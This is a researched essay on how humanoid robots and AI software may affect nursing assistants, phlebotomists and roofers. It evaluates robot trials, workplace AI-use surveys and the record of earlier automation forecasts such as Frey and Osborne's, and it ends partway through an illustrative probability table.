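Helix 2.5 is the best evidence so far that robots can learn manual work from human behavior. After this training, it did much better even at folding cloth. π0.7 folded shirts with simple two-fingered grippers, so at least some useful handwork doesn't require a humanlike hand. Robots are also beginning to record touch, and Figure's now have sensors in their fingertips.

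These replies show that robots can do more without touch data than Brooks's argument suggests. They don't show that touch is unnecessary, because towels and toys are hard to damage. A robot can squeeze a towel twice as hard as it needs to without harming it. Touch matters more when what the robot handles could be hurt or damaged, or when the hand hides it from the camera, as when a nursing assistant slides an arm under a patient's back. The fingertip sensors will help only as fast as robots can gather experience, which is a slow way to collect data. Ordinary video of people is plentiful but doesn't record touch.

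The forecasts differ much more than the evidence does. Scientific American quotes Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, calling general-purpose robots "a few-years-away problem" in March 2025. Brooks wrote that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Agility has contracts but is still losing money, so it hasn't proved him wrong yet. Jie Tan, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, expects robots in our daily lives in five to ten years. Rachman and colleagues report that three years earlier he would have said probably not in his lifetime. Because his estimate fell so quickly, it is sensible to allow for it falling again.

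Brooks is also skeptical about cost. Motors and metal don't shrink the way computer chips do, and he thinks the price of such machines might fall by a factor of four at most, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports. The materials for Agility's previous robot cost $125,000, but a quarter of that is about $31,000, which is within the $20,000 to $50,000 range where the consultancy McKinsey estimates humanoids can compete with human labor, according to Black. So dexterity and reliability look like bigger obstacles than price.

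### Safety near people

Cutting the power to an ordinary factory robot makes it safe. A robot that balances on two legs falls over if its power is cut, and a full-size one is heavy enough to injure somebody. Brooks advises people to stay at least three meters away from a full-size walking robot, but a robot would have to be closer than that to help a patient out of bed.

BMW dealt with the problem by adding barriers and partitions around its humanoid. Agility is trying to make its new Digit robot safe without them. Digit has an emergency stop button, and when it meets a safety problem it can't interpret, it puts down its load and squats. That is sensible when the load is a plastic crate, but a robot holding a patient halfway between a bed and a wheelchair may have no safe place to put the patient down.

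Safety standards lag behind the robots. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has an established standard for factory robots and, since 2014, one for personal care robots. In 2025 it was developing another, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. Standards like this usually take about three years, so companies are designing and selling humanoids before the rules for them are settled. Because the new standard is for industrial robots, it wouldn't by itself establish that a walking robot is safe in a nursing home. Wheeled robots avoid part of the safety problem and suit hospital corridors, but they are no use on a pitched roof.

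Reliability is part of safety too. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that moves as intended 99 percent of the time would make 100 mistakes in 10,000 movements. If a nursing assistant helps residents in and out of bed 20 times a shift, a robot doing the same work with a 99 percent success rate would fail on average once every five shifts, and some of those failures would be falls. Figure's robots succeed at making an empty bed about two-thirds of the time.

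### Beds with people in them, and roofs

The tasks robots are learning now overlap with the less central parts of a nursing assistant's job. Changing linens, collecting laundry, fetching water and tidying rooms are close to what Figure and Physical Intelligence have shown robots doing, and a nursing home can tolerate small mistakes in this work, such as a badly folded towel. Rachman and colleagues open their article with a hopeful scene of a care home in 2036, where humanoids do similar chores, such as carrying food and making beds, while people still do most of the personal care, including helping residents eat and keeping them company.

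None of these developers has published success rates for washing, lifting or turning a person. Salvador cites a 2025 review of 41 studies of robots for older people, which found benefits for depression and quality of life but also concerns about usability and safety. As she notes, the review covers many kinds of robot and doesn't show that the humanoids now on sale can safely give personal care. Collecting training data will also be harder than it was for towels. It is easier to film thousands of people making their own beds than to film frail residents in the bath, some of whom can't give consent. A robot also can't learn to lift patients by trial and error, because it could drop and injure them.

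Training data should be easier to collect for roofing, since filming a crew raises few privacy problems and a robot can ruin any number of shingles on a practice roof. But a roof is harder to work on than the level indoor floors used in all the results above. A roofing robot would have to balance on a slope covered in loose debris while carrying heavy material, and Rachman and colleagues say that a strong wind might knock even an advanced humanoid off balance. Nobody has reported a trial of a general-purpose robot tearing off an old roof or fitting flashing around a chimney.

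Progress from 8 to 56 percent in a single experiment is a good reason not to assume that robots will remain unable to do these tasks. But for robots to lift patients routinely by 2031, they would have to learn the task, pass trials with frail people, satisfy regulators and reach many nursing homes, all within five years. Aletta, which has a much narrower task and published trial results, was still in little regular use two years after its European approval. Robots will quite likely make beds and carry laundry in nursing homes by 2031. They could also be routinely lifting residents or replacing roofs by then, but that would require much faster progress outside the laboratory than any of these companies has achieved so far.

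## Can AI change a hands-on job without doing the physical part?

A nursing assistant who takes a resident's blood pressure has to wrap a cuff around an arm, record the reading and decide whether to tell a nurse. Automating the first step would require a robot. Software that a hospital can already buy can do the recording and some of the deciding.

The other two jobs also combine physical work with other tasks. Phlebotomists check names and labels against orders, and roofers measure roofs, estimate materials and choose repairs. Tomlinson and colleagues found that Copilot could help people with a larger part of their work than it could do by itself. They also found that in more physical occupations, AI is more likely to assist workers than to take over their tasks. They did not measure whether the help made anyone more productive, which an employer would want to know when deciding how many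 people to hire.

### What the software does

Nursing assistants chart what residents ate and drank, when staff turned them in bed, and anything unusual. AI tools can turn speech into an entry or summarize one shift's notes for the next. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, examines a charting tool from Epic, whose software holds many US hospitals' patient records. Wells and Park found limited evidence about how AI tools fit into health care, and little is known about whether the tools save money.

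One report opens with Susan, a fictional nurse based on the combined experiences of real nurses. She spends much of her night shift checking AI-generated summaries and orders for errors. If checking a note takes as long as writing it, the tool saves no time. A nursing assistant's entries are shorter and more standard than a nurse's, so there are fewer chances for error but also less time to save.

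Monitoring tools watch patients through cameras or bed sensors and alert staff to a possible fall. In Susan's story, a remote "virtual nurse" interrupts her while she is with one patient and sends her to another. Such an alert changes which patient she sees next, but someone still has to go to the patient. The best evidence of an effect still comes from the Japanese nursing homes, where monitoring robots were associated with higher employment. Staff can be monitored too. In a survey described in *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026), 65 percent of hospital nursing professionals reported behavioral tracking.

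Scheduling software could affect jobs more directly. The system at Susan's hospital sets how many nurses work each shift and which ones, and she found nobody on the staff who could override it. Similar software can book blood draws at quieter times, or combine two orders so that a patient needs only one draw.

Software can measure a roof from aerial photographs by identifying each flat surface, estimating its slope and calculating its area. A roof that rises 6 inches for every 12 inches across has about 1.12 times the area of the floor beneath it, so a 2,000-square-foot footprint needs about 2,240 square feet of shingles, plus waste. Measuring this way can save a visit and a climb, but photographs don't show rotten boards under the shingles. Much of the time saved is that of whoever prices the job, often the owner or a salesperson, so the crew on the roof may notice no difference.

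AI could also guide less trained workers through a task, for example by showing a roofer's helper the order in which pieces of flashing overlap. The best-known evidence for this kind of help comes from desk work. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) found in *Generative AI at Work* that an AI assistant that suggested replies helped customer support agents resolve about 15 percent more problems an hour, with the largest gains among less experienced agents. I expect smaller gains on a roof, because a support agent can send the suggested reply unchanged, while the helper still has to cut and bend the metal.

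### How many hands-on workers use AI

In June 2026, 21 percent of US blue-collar workers used AI at work at least monthly, compared with 54 percent of white-collar workers. The figures are from an Ipsos survey of 1,533 people, published in Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026).

Gallup, which surveys larger samples, found that 17 percent of people whose jobs can't be done remotely used AI at least a few times a week in late 2025, up from 8 percent in mid-2023, according to Kemp, in *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4*. Among people whose jobs can be done remotely, 40 percent did. The non-remote group includes surgeons and shop managers, so the figure for roofers is probably lower. Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, used Gallup data from early 2026 and found that under 15 percent of workers in personal care, and in transport and moving,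 used AI that often. By August, 32 percent of all US employees did, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Survey results for health care are harder to interpret because they often combine doctors with nursing assistants. *U.S. Health Care Workers Report Lower Workplace AI Use Than Peers* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a March 2026 Census Bureau survey in which about one in three health care workers, including support staff, had used AI at work in the previous week, and 17.4 percent used it for administrative tasks. Only about a tenth of the people contacted responded. *Nurses’ daily AI use doubles* (Twenter, 2026) reports that 32 percent of nurses now use AI daily, mainly for patient education, communication and administration. That looks high compared with Gallup's August data, in which daily use was no more than 17 percent in any industry outside technology, finance and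 professional services.

The highest figure for manual industries comes from Canada, where half of heavy industrial workers use AI, according to a report by the company Punchcard Systems described in *Half of heavy industrial workers use AI, but workplace training is lacking* (Nichols, 2026). Heavy industrial companies also employ engineers, planners and office staff, which may explain part of the gap between this figure and the 21 percent for American blue-collar workers.

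Workers can use AI without gaining much from it. Carrier Management (2026) reports that about 6 in 10 AI users in health care, management and technology told Gallup it had made them at least somewhat more productive, compared with 45 percent of those in service jobs. These figures are self-reported, and they may leave out people who stopped using AI because they found it useless.

The surveys probably understate how much AI affects hands-on workers, because they measure what people say they use. Susan encounters at least eight kinds of AI in one shift, but several affect her without her choosing to use them. If a scheduling program sets a nursing assistant's hours, she could still truthfully tell a pollster that she never uses AI.

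### What workplace Copilot records add

The 2024 Copilot conversations mixed work with home cooking and other leisure. In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated much of the analysis on M365 Copilot Chat, the version Microsoft sells to organizations. They classified 105,000 conversations from February 2026 and estimate that 82 to 89 percent of the tool's use is for work.

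The new data still has effectively no coverage of the two largest general activities in the US labor market, "Handling and Moving Objects" and "Performing General Physical Activities", which make up 23 percent of all labor. So people using a consumer chatbot at home doesn't fully explain the gap in the 2024 data. However, the new records are also skewed toward office workers, since a roofer is less likely to have a company Microsoft account. The researchers sorted users by job title into twenty occupational groups, none of which is for building trades.

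The more interesting result for hands-on jobs is that documenting and recording information is a common use of workplace Copilot, but less common than the number of people who do such work would suggest. Counts and colleagues see this as room for growth, but it could also mean that many workers keep their records in other software. Nursing assistants usually chart in their employer's records system, and Copilot data doesn't include anything an AI tool does there.

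People use Copilot for some of the relevant activities, but only in small amounts. Preparing medical documents accounts for about 1 percent of what users wanted to do, and maintaining health records, scheduling appointments and estimating project costs for less than half a percent each. People in health care jobs used Copilot to summarize material more than any other group, in about 7 percent of their prompts.

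Applicability scores are much higher in the new study than in the old one. Administrative support scores 0.55, compared with 0.26 in the old study's consumer data. The users and the model that classified the conversations both changed, so the increase doesn't mean that exposure doubled. The new study has no separate scores for roofers or nursing assistants, but in both datasets office work scores far above physical work.

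### Which tasks the software takes

If AI takes over part of the nonphysical work, pay could rise or fall. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that the direction depends on whether machines remove the harder or the easier tasks in a job.

They define expertise as the ability to do a particular task. It raises pay partly by keeping out people who lack it. In their model, an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and each worker must be able to do all the ones that machines haven't taken over. A worker with expertise *e* can do a task of difficulty *t* only when *e* is at least *t*, so the hardest remaining task determines who can enter the occupation.

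When machines take over a job's hardest tasks, more people qualify for it, so employment rises and pay falls. When they take over the simpler tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise on average, so fewer people qualify, employment falls and pay rises. These changes are all relative to the rest of the economy.

In the main example, computers took over the routine tasks of accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks kept the problem-solving, while inventory clerks were left mostly with counting, stocking and weighing.

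| Occupation | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Real hourly pay in 1980 | Real hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They acknowledge that employers may instead have needed fewer of the accounting clerks because each clerk became so productive. They also found that occupations that lost tasks overall tended to shrink, however difficult those tasks were. A forecast therefore needs to consider both how much work disappears and how much expertise that work required.

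For nursing assistants, the pessimistic case is that the expert part of the job is measuring vital signs, noticing changes and writing them up. If sensors and software took over all of that, mostly washing, lifting and feeding would remain. In the model, anyone can do physical tasks that need no formal training, so pay would fall relative to other jobs and more people could enter. In the optimistic case, the expert part is calming a frightened resident or moving someone safely after a hip operation, and the paperwork is simple, so removing it would raise pay.

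I find the optimistic case more convincing as a description of the skill involved, but employers don't necessarily pay for that skill. The researchers' measure might also miss it, because it rates a task as more expert when its description uses rare words specific to a field, and descriptions of bathing and dressing use everyday words.

The law also partly determines who can enter the job. Nursing homes that take Medicare or Medicaid must use nursing assistants with at least 75 hours of training, and software wouldn't change that by itself. The pessimistic case would be stronger if regulators or employers cut training requirements after these tools came into use, and if pay then fell relative to similar jobs while employment grew. Rising pay, stricter hiring and fewer new entrants would support the optimistic case. Researchers would need to compare employers that adopted the tools with similar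 ones that hadn't, because a shortage of carers can also raise pay.

Aerial measurement probably removes one of a roofer's simpler tasks, since taking dimensions and multiplying them is easier than making a chimney watertight. The model would therefore predict slightly higher pay and a trade that is harder to enter. But if the crew never did the estimating, its work doesn't change. Guidance software could have the opposite effect. If a helper could follow instructions on a phone to flash a chimney well enough to keep the rain out, experienced roofers would lose part of their advantage. Evidence of this would be helpers doing flashing without an increase in leaks, and a smaller pay gap between helpers and roofers.

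The argument that AI makes a job easier to enter holds only if software takes over a task completely. A nursing assistant who writes half the notes still needs to know how to write them.

### Halving the paperwork

Suppose a nursing assistant spends 15 percent of an eight-hour shift, or 72 minutes, on paperwork. If AI halves that time, the 36 minutes saved can raise hands-on time from 408 minutes to 444, an increase of 8.8 percent. In general, if paperwork takes a share *p* of the shift and AI removes a fraction *s* of it, hands-on time can rise by *ps*/(1 − *p*). If the extra care also has to be charted, the gain in this example falls to about 8.1 percent.

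The number of staff the employer needs depends on how much more care it wants to provide. If the nursing home provides the same amount of care as before, it needs 7.5 percent fewer hours. If it provides 8.1 percent more care, it needs the same hours as before, and beyond that it has to hire. A home where call bells often go unanswered could spend all the saved hours on its current residents.

The time saved also has to add up to a full shift before a nursing home can schedule fewer assistants. If 14 nursing assistants working at the same time each saved 36 minutes, the home could schedule one fewer. A team of four would save less than two and a half hours, so the home could shorten somebody's shift but not remove it. Many states also set minimum staffing levels for nursing homes, and a home already at the minimum can't cut hours.

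The assumption that AI halves the paperwork is generous. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reports a survey estimate that generative AI saved 2.2 percent of all US work hours in May 2026. Because 45.2 percent of workers used it, the average user saved about 5 percent of their hours, compared with 7.5 percent in the example. The average saving also depends on how many nursing assistants use AI. In the Census survey, 17.4 percent of health care workers used it for administration. If only that share of nursing assistants used it for paperwork, the average saving would be about six minutes per shift, even if AI halved the paperwork of those who used it.

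### When the physical task sets the pace

A skeptic would say that even this overstates the effect, because the physical work limits how much gets done. Nursing homes are busiest when residents get up and around meals. Assistants don't write notes at seven in the morning, when six people are waiting to be dressed, so writing them faster in the afternoon doesn't reduce the number of staff needed in the morning. Some residents also need two people to lift them, and two assistants who each save a few minutes may not be free at the same moment.

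The skeptic's case is even stronger in roofing. Suppose a crew of five replaces a roof in two eight-hour days, which is 80 hours of labor, and the estimate takes another two hours. If aerial images cut an hour and a half from the estimate, total labor falls by less than 2 percent, and installing the shingles takes just as long. The saving is larger for a company that wins only one in four of the jobs it prices. It spends eight hours on estimates for every roof it replaces, so the images save six of its 88 hours, or about 7 percent. But those hours are the estimator's, and roofers would be affected mainly if cheaper estimates led to lower prices and more orders.

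The skeptic's argument is weaker for blood draws, because a collection center's staffing depends on when patients arrive as well as on how many there are. Suppose 72 patients come in an eight-hour day and each takes five minutes. One phlebotomist could do those six hours of work if the patients came at an even rate. If half of them arrive in the first two hours, the center has three hours of work to do in two, so it needs a second phlebotomist or patients will wait in a long queue.

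Better scheduling could therefore remove the need for the second phlebotomist, even if nobody draws blood faster and the software does none of the tasks that O*NET lists for phlebotomists. In practice it would remove only part of that need, because many blood tests require fasting and patients who have skipped breakfast want a morning appointment.

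## How have earlier automation forecasts fared on these jobs?

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne gave roofers a 90 percent probability of being automatable, higher than for about three-quarters of the 702 US occupations they rated. Dredge operators, whose AI applicability score is zero, got 92 percent.

The two Oxford researchers are better known for their overall estimate that 47 percent of US employment was in occupations at high risk of automation. Their study had more than 4,100 citations by August 2019, according to Coelli and Borland's *Behind the headline number* (2019). Many readers took the estimate as a forecast with a date. *Oops the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022), from the US think tank ITIF, describes it as an estimate that technology would probably eliminate 47 percent of jobs over the next 20 years.

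Frey and Osborne called these jobs only "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and did not estimate how many would actually be automated. But they also wrote that computers were likely to replace high-probability occupations "relatively soon", which contributed to readers mistaking their work for a forecast of how many jobs would be automated.

### From 70 occupations to 702

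Frey and Osborne started with 70 occupations they felt sure about. With a group of machine learning researchers, they read each one's O*NET description and asked whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do all of the job's tasks, given enough data. They gave a 1 for yes, as with dishwashers and industrial truck operators (who mostly drive forklifts), and a 0 for no, as with plumbers and registered nurses.

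To rate the rest, they identified three engineering bottlenecks, or kinds of work that machines still did badly: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. They measured these using nine O*NET ratings. For perception and manipulation, they used finger dexterity, manual dexterity and how often the job involves cramped spaces. The other six ratings included originality, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.

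A statistical classifier then learned how the nine ratings related to the 70 labels. It gives an occupation a high probability if its ratings resemble those of the jobs labeled 1. To do this, it computes a number *f* for each occupation and converts it to a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)). An *f* of 0 gives 50 percent, and an *f* of about 2.2 gives 90 percent.

When the researchers trained the classifier on half of the labeled jobs and tested it on the other half, it ranked a randomly chosen automatable job above a non-automatable one about 89 percent of the time. That is a good result, but it shows only that the nine ratings predict the labels well. If the experts were wrong about what machines could do, the classifier would have learned their mistakes. Its results could also differ from their labels. The experts had labeled waiters as not automatable, but the classifier gave the job a 0.94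 probability of being automatable.

Occupations at 0.7 or above counted as high risk, and those below 0.3 as low risk. The 47 percent figure depends heavily on the 0.7 cutoff. Coelli and Borland found that 64 percent of workers would be at high risk with a cutoff of 0.5, and 31 percent with a cutoff of 0.9.

The roofers' 0.90 came from the classifier. The experts labeled only two construction trades, plumbers (0) and sheet metal workers (1), and did not judge roofers directly.

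Nursing assistants and phlebotomists have no entry. The closest titles to nursing assistants are home health aides at 0.39, psychiatric aides at 0.47 and personal care aides at 0.74. A catch-all group of other healthcare support workers, which may have included phlebotomists, scored 0.63. Home health aides and personal care aides do much of the same work, yet one is rated moderate risk and the other high risk, so these scores are little help in estimating what nursing assistants would have scored.

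### Two rankings of the same jobs

Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, matched the 2013 probabilities to the first version of Microsoft's scores and to official employment counts. Some of the contrasts are extreme:

| Occupation | Probability of automation, 2013 | AI applicability score, July 2025 | Change in employment, 2019–2024 |
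|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial truck operators | 0.93 | 0.01 | +28% |
| Dredge operators | 0.92 | 0.00 | −34% |
| Roofers | 0.90 | 0.01 | +5% |
| Dishwashers | 0.77 | 0.02 | −8% |
| Roofers' helpers | 0.72 | 0.01 | −42% |
| Customer service representatives | 0.55 | 0.44 | −7% |
| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | 0.49 | −9% |
| Writers and authors | 0.04 | 0.45 | +4% |

The two columns of scores measure different things. Frey and Osborne estimated what machines of any kind, including robots, might be able to do over the coming decades. Microsoft's researchers studied what people used one chatbot, Copilot, for in 2024. The two scores for industrial truck operators can therefore both be right. A forklift is a good candidate for a self-driving system because it moves standard pallets around a building designed for wheels, but people can't use Copilot to drive one.

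Writers, unlike roofers, now look more exposed to automation than they did in 2013. Creative work looked then as if it would resist automation for decades, but language models could do much of it within ten years. That is a reason to be cautious about any list of things machines can't do, including the physical tasks that keep roofers' exposure scores low today.

### Why roofers came out so high

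The difference in questions explains only part of the roofers' score of 0.90. Frey and Osborne expected perception and manipulation to remain hard for robots, with the problems "unlikely to be fully resolved in the next decade or two". Roofing involves many of these problems, so by their own reasoning it should have been fairly safe from automation.

Frey and Osborne's classifier gave handwork very little weight as protection against automation. High-risk occupations had an average manual dexterity rating of 36, compared with 22 for low-risk ones. Coelli and Borland confirmed that occupations with higher dexterity ratings tended to get higher probabilities of automation, although a bottleneck should lower them. They think this is probably because jobs with a lot of handwork tend to need less originality and persuasion. The classifier had learned to treat those two skills as strong protection,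 and roofing requires little of either.

A real bottleneck would also prevent a job from being fully automated, rather than just raise or lower the probability as a rating does. If a machine can't fit flashing around a chimney, it can't do all of a roofer's job, however easy the other tasks are. Coelli and Borland doubt that the classifier was flexible enough to capture this.

Frey and Osborne attributed the high probabilities in construction to prefabrication, which moves work from irregular building sites into factories, where robots can do it under controlled conditions. This argument is sound for new houses but doesn't apply well to roofing, because most residential roofing jobs replace the shingles on an existing house. For roofers, their written judgment about manipulation has held up better than the probability they published.

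The experts' labels were another weakness. Coelli and Borland point to accountants, whom the experts labeled fully automatable even though their O*NET tasks include interviewing staff and interpreting a company's results. They suspect that the machine learning researchers knew little about the occupations and were inclined to expect large effects from their own field. In 2026 the label for accountants looks more reasonable than it did in 2019, but the same kind of optimism about automating dishwashers' work looks premature.

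### Splitting up the question

Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected that people with the same job title do different tasks, so a machine might replace some of these workers and not others. They used an international survey in which workers reported their tasks, estimated how those tasks related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, and then predicted a probability for each worker. This method put only 9 percent of US jobs at high risk.

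Coelli and Borland argue that most of the fall from 47 to 9 percent comes not from counting tasks but from the survey data, which sorted workers into only 39 broad occupational groups and so blurred the differences between occupations. Suppose one group contains equal numbers of roofers, at 0.90, and plumbers, at 0.35. Their average is about 0.63, so neither counts as high risk, even though there is no new information about roofing. The 9 percent is therefore weak evidence that roofers are safe.

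Michael Webb, whose patent-based AI scores differ greatly from other measures, scored occupations separately for exposure to robots, software and AI. For each technology, he compared the verbs and nouns in patents with those in O*NET's task descriptions. Robot patents overlapped most with manual and lower-paid work, and forklift drivers were among the most exposed. AI patents overlapped more with highly skilled jobs. Separate scores are better than a single score for assessing hands-on work, because an occupation can score high for one technology and low for another.

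Webb also found that employment and pay fell between 1980 and 2010 in the occupations most exposed to robots. But the robots of those decades mostly worked in factories, and a patent on an idea doesn't mean that anyone has built a machine that can work on a wet roof.

### Did the risky occupations lose jobs?

Coelli and Borland compared the 2013 probabilities with the change in US employment from 2013 to 2018. Employment in high-risk occupations grew by about 7.4 percent and in the rest by about 10.9 percent, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The relationship was clearer when they used the full range of probabilities. An occupation rated certain to be automatable would have grown 6.6 percentage points less over the five years than one rated certain not to be.

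However, economists could already predict job growth more simply, by whether a job is routine and whether it is mainly manual or mental. Once Coelli and Borland accounted for those two traits, the 2013 probabilities did not improve the predictions by more than chance could explain. Routine office and sales work grew by only about 1 percent, while manual occupations grew by 11 or 12 percent, about as fast as managerial and professional ones.

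The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) offers more support for the forecasts. It used a different set of estimates, in which 14 percent of jobs were at high risk, and followed 38 broad occupations in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew by 6 percent on average in the riskier half of occupations and by 18 percent in the other half. *Assessing the employment impact of technological change and automation*, a paper from the EU's vocational training agency, also found that occupations once labeled fully automatable were more likely to grow slowly or shrink.

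These forecasts had some success in predicting which occupations would grow more slowly. They were much worse at predicting which jobs would disappear, since employment grew even in the riskier half of occupations in the OECD data. They were also far off for some occupations. Food preparation assistants had the highest estimated risk, with half of their jobs in danger, but had the second-fastest growth. Personal care workers, the group closest to nursing assistants, had roughly average risk and above-average growth. Building workers had above-average risk and below-average growth, though construction also rises and falls with the housing market.

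Slow growth in an occupation at high risk of automation doesn't show that machines caused it. Employment can also grow while machines take over tasks, as it did for bank tellers, so growth doesn't show that no tasks were automated. BLS suggests that warehouse employment could grow in the same way if automation makes online shopping cheaper, which might help explain the 28 percent growth in industrial truck operators.

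In the same 2022 article, BLS tracked the occupations that writers on automation most often call doomed. It found little sign that job losses in these occupations had sped up since 1999 or would by 2029. Population growth and changes in the tasks within a job, which the automation forecasts mostly left out, had helped offset the effects of technology.

### The Chicago comparison

The working paper by Broady and colleagues is the most recent test and the only one that includes Microsoft's scores. Chicago Fed slides presenting the results match 73 of the 80 occupations on Microsoft's highest and lowest lists to the 2013 probabilities, while the tables in the July 2026 paper match 70.

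| Risk of automation in 2013 | Occupations in slides | Average change in employment, 2019–2024 | Occupations in paper | Average change in employment, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | −2.6% | 36 | −3% |
| Moderate | 18 | −6.3% | 18 | −6% |
| Low | 19 | +1.9% | 16 | +8% |

The low-risk average differs because the slides include three more occupations. The slides' figure for one of them, "Surgical Assistants/Physician Assistants", is almost certainly wrong. It shows a 79 percent loss of jobs in five years, apparently because the calculation counted the larger of these two separate occupations in 2019 and the smaller one in 2024. The paper's 8 percent is therefore the better figure for the low-risk average.

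In both versions, low-risk occupations did best, as the 2013 probabilities would suggest, but moderate-risk occupations did worse than high-risk ones. Even a small occupation can shift these averages because every occupation gets equal weight. For example, employment of fashion and other models rose by 131 percent. Without that small occupation, the high-risk average would be about −6.4 percent, the same as the moderate-risk average.

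The sample is also an odd test of the 2013 forecast because it contains only jobs at the two extremes of Microsoft's ranking. The forecast rated only four of the low-scoring jobs in the paper's tables as low risk: ship engineers, oral surgeons, prosthodontists and supervisors of firefighters. Those four grew by an average of 27 percent, while the other 30 low-scoring jobs, most of them manual, shrank by an average of about 5.5 percent. Four well-paid specialties can't show much about manual work in general, even though the gap is large.

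Broady and colleagues also added up employment in the jobs with the lowest AI applicability scores. It fell 9.5 percent, from 3.97 million in 2019 to 3.59 million in 2020, then recovered to 3.91 million by 2024, still 1.3 percent below its 2019 level. Employment in the jobs with the highest scores did better, falling 4.2 percent in 2020 and ending the period 4 percent above its 2019 level.

The pandemic accounts for much of this. Dishwashers, hotel cleaners and massage therapists lost their customers in 2020, while writers and programmers could work from home. The order reverses if the comparison starts in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out: by 2024, employment had risen 5.7 percent in the low-scoring jobs and about 2 percent in the high-scoring ones. Neither period isolates the effect of AI, because restaurants and hotels were still recovering after 2022.

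Even the 1.3 percent shortfall, about 52,000 jobs, may not be real. The total covers 35 low-scoring occupations, one more than the tables do, and the extra one seems to be the mismatched surgical assistants. The United States had roughly 120,000 physician assistants in 2019, so a false loss of 79 percent of them would be about 94,000 jobs, more than the shortfall.

Average pay in the low-scoring jobs rose 25 percent over the five years, compared with 22 percent in the high-scoring ones. Roofers' pay also rose 25 percent, but prices rose about 23 percent, so their real pay hardly changed.

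Roofers' helpers had a lower forecast probability of automation than roofers, yet their jobs fell by 42 percent while roofers' jobs grew by 5 percent. Machines are unlikely to explain the decline, because shingle-laying robots are still prototypes. Employers may have hired or reclassified some of the same people as roofers, which would change the counts without changing who did the work.

Of the three occupations, only roofers are in the comparison, because the other two had no 2013 probability to match.

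### The three jobs since 2012

When Frey and Osborne's paper came out, the latest BLS counts, for 2012, were roughly 101,000 phlebotomists, 133,000 roofers and 1.48 million nursing assistants. The most recent counts are about 140,000, 167,000 and 1.51 million. The number of phlebotomists has grown by almost 40 percent and the number of roofers by about a quarter, compared with about 17 percent for US employment as a whole. The number of nursing assistants has barely changed.

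These changes fit neither ranking well. Roofers had the highest probability of automation, but their employment grew strongly, although part of that growth was a recovery from a poor year for construction in 2012. Nursing assistance was the disappointing occupation, and the occupations closest to it in the 2013 list were mostly at moderate risk.

Robots can't be the reason, because people still do nearly all the lifting and washing in hospitals and nursing homes. More plausible causes are low pay, which makes the jobs hard to fill, and the shift from nursing homes to care at home. Employment of personal care aides, rated 0.74, nearly doubled between 2013 and 2018, though changes in how the government counted home care workers probably exaggerate the increase.

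An ordinary employment forecast, unrelated to automation, was also badly wrong about nursing assistants. In 2013 BLS projected about 1.79 million of them by 2022, but in 2025 there were still almost 300,000 fewer than that. An analyst who saw only the shortfall could easily have blamed automation for it.

### Testing a forecast with no date

The BLS projection named a year, so we can say that it failed. Frey and Osborne's estimate of 0.90 for roofers is much harder to judge, because they wrote that the truth about an occupation can be known only once it has been computerized, "at some indeterminate point in the future". On that reading, evidence that roofers are still working could never prove the estimate wrong.

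Adding a date makes the forecast for roofers testable. If "a decade or two" means ten years, the forecast failed in 2023. Suppose instead that it means a 90 percent chance of full automation within 20 years, with every year equally likely. Thirteen of those years have now passed. The initial chance of automation in the last seven years was 0.9 × 7/20, or 0.315, and the chance of no automation within the 20 years was 0.1. Thirteen years without automated roofing would therefore lower the probability of automation by 2033 by only 14 points, from 90 percent to about 76 percent (0.315/0.415).

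That calculation uses only roofers, and the other high-risk occupations are much stronger evidence. If 100 occupations each had a probability of 0.90 and the same even timetable, machines should by now be able to do about 58 of them completely. Nothing close to that has happened among the manual occupations on the list. Large numbers of people still work as forklift drivers, cement masons and dishwashers, so the even timetable is wrong for manual work.

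A forecaster could still defend the 0.90 estimate by arguing that most of the automation will come only once general-purpose robots are good enough. Past employment can't refute this, because until then it would look the same whether or not the forecast was right. For the same reason, 13 years of growth in roofing jobs is poor evidence that roofers, who have low exposure scores today, will be safe from automation in the 2030s.

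## How should a forecast of jobs and pay use a low exposure score?

Before a machine takes a task away from workers, somebody has to build one that can do the task. The machine has to work reliably and legally with real patients or on real roofs, and cost less than the workers it would replace. Employers then have to buy it and reorganize the work around it.

An exposure score is evidence only about whether software can do a task. Roofers' low score is no reason to think that a roofing robot won't work or will be too expensive. High scores have the same limits, since software that can draft a contract may still make too many mistakes for a law firm to use it unchecked.

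A forecaster can write the chance that machines take over a task as a product:

P(takeover) = P(capable) × P(reliable and lawful) × P(cheaper) × P(adopted)

Each probability is for a machine that has met all the conditions to the left. P(cheaper), for example, is the chance that a capable, reliable and lawful machine costs less than a worker.

### Turning a resident in bed by 2031

Suppose we want to estimate the chance that by the end of 2031, at least a tenth of US nursing homes will use robots for most of the work of turning residents in bed. The answer depends heavily on how fast robots improve in general, so the table has one column for slow progress and one for fast. All the probabilities in it are assumptions chosen to show the method.

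| Condition | Slow progress (assumed 75% likely) | Fast progress (assumed 25% likely) |
|---|---|---|
| A robot can turn a resident | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| It is reliable and lawful | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| It costs less than staff | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| A tenth of homes adopt it in time | 0.2 | 0.5 |
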